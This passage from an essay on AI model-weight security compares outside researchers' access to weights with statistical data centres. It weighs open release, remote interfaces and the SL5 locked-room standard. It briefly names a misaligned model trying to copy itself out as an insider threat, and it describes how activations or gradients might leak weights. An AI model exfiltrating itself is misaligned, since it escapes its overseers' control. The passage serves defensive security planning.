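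A good record is therefore less reassuring for model weights than for statistical data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 outside groups each hold a copy of the weights, and that each has a 0.5% chance per year of letting it escape. Over five years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A statistical agency might tolerate the same rate of minor breaches, since it can suspend the researcher and carry on, but even one escape of the weights can't be undone. This is an argument against handing out copies, and it applies with much less force to an interface through which no researcher ever receives the weights.

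The likely adversaries also differ, so Ritchie's case for worrying less about deliberate intruders does not carry over to AI developers. A government has little reason to steal a labour force survey, but a leading AI model could be worth a long and expensive operation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on the task with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could recruit a researcher who seems honest, or take over an honest researcher's computer. Training courses and good intentions do little to prevent such a takeover.

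Carelessness is still a problem. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of risk from outside access, including three that would be familiar to any data service: accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Their severity ratings are judgements that draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not counts of incidents. Google supported the project. In 2026 ITPro named the testing company Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A specialist evaluator may be more careful than an academic, but when several developers use the same one, its mistakes can affect them all.

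Unlike a dataset, a model can also act. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the system as a distinct kind of insider threat. A researcher who studies such a model is responsible for containing it as well as keeping it secret.

Sworn status makes the Census Bureau's researchers liable to prosecution like its own staff, whereas AI evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and engagement letters. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime in many countries, but there is no settled legal status, recognised by every developer, that lets an outsider work with weights after one background check and under one set of penalties. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, which they consider the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but they are unsure whether even that would be enough. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators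 would presumably have a public employee's legal duties, but academics would not.

A developer has much more at stake in what an evaluator discovers about its model than ONS usually has in what an economist discovers about wages. This makes it dangerous to adopt the most effective penalty used by research data centres, cutting off a whole institution. A developer could use it to punish an unwelcome finding, and an evaluator who feared this might soften the report. An independent body like Britain's Research Accreditation Panel could decide who qualifies and which breaches deserve exclusion, while the developer runs the servers. The verification organisations in the two rival bills might grow into that role, but only if the companies they examine could not dismiss them.

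### Open release, remote interfaces or a locked room

Open release lets researchers work from anywhere. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can inspect them and repeat someone else's experiment, and no company can withdraw access because it dislikes the result. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that open release may remain the right choice for most systems. However, the developer gives up control, and the same paper cites reports that military users adopted Meta's open models even though the licence banned military use.

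An open model, like any file that anyone may download, has to be close to harmless. A developer unwilling to publish its best model could still publish an older or smaller one. As with Germany's coarser files, researchers could develop their methods on the substitute but would need the original to answer some questions.

For models above a safety threshold, *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting vetted researchers download the weights, and cites UK Biobank as an example. This seems the weakest of the middle options because it puts complete copies beyond the developer's control and relies almost entirely on the researchers to protect them. UK Biobank's leaks show how that can fail. The paper also suggests a closed environment where researchers use the model without access to the raw weights, which fits the data centres' experience much better.

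Remote research interfaces build on that idea. A researcher sends a request or a program to the developer's servers, which run it and return the results. This is closer to remote execution than to a remote desktop. Model researchers lose less than economists do by not seeing the raw numbers, because a trillion weights are too many to read by eye. They need particular activations, or the effect of changing particular weights, and a program can return those.

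The hard part is checking the outputs that researchers receive. ONS can set a minimum count for each cell of a table, but nobody has an equivalent rule for a file of activations. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can work out a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and that access to activations and gradients (the signals that guide training) might let them recover some of the parameters or even the weights. Staff could not tell by looking whether a million activations were harmless. But the developer can cap how many each project receives, log every request, and close the account when the project ends.

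An interface also takes staff time. Running code by hand limited Statistics Canada to very few projects, so developers that want more than a handful of outside projects would need to automate most of the work, as the German employment institute did. Secure enclaves are not yet a complete solution, because they still require all parties to be online at the same time.

The case for a locked room is strongest for the most capable models. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranked levels of security by the attackers they could withstand. The highest level, SL5, is meant to stop the most determined operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, turned that level into a draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

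Under the draft, the protected network has no outside connection. Inside it, separate enclaves hold every system that works directly with the weights, including those for research on a model's internals. The enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical device limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At a hypothetical limit of 10,000 bytes a second, copying out a trillion-byte model would take more than three years, even if every other defence had failed. Anything larger than the limit allows has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

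The plan does allow work from a distance. An office in San Francisco could join the protected network over encrypted links if it met the same building standards as the main site. Only people with the highest of the five clearances could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. This resembles the German guest room in Michigan, but with much stronger physical security.

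Requiring researchers to work on site is better justified for model weights than it was for most microdata. Working from home requires a connection between the researcher's computer and the network that holds the weights, and a state that took over the computer could use it to get into the network. Without that connection, an attacker has to get a person into the building. The risk that someone will photograph the screen has little to do with this justification.

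For less capable models, the same precautions would probably do more harm than good, because few academics could obtain the clearance or move near an approved site. Much therefore depends on which models count as the most capable, and the draft lets each developer set that threshold. A developer that wanted fewer outsiders could set it low, although the expense of a sealed network is a good reason to set it high.
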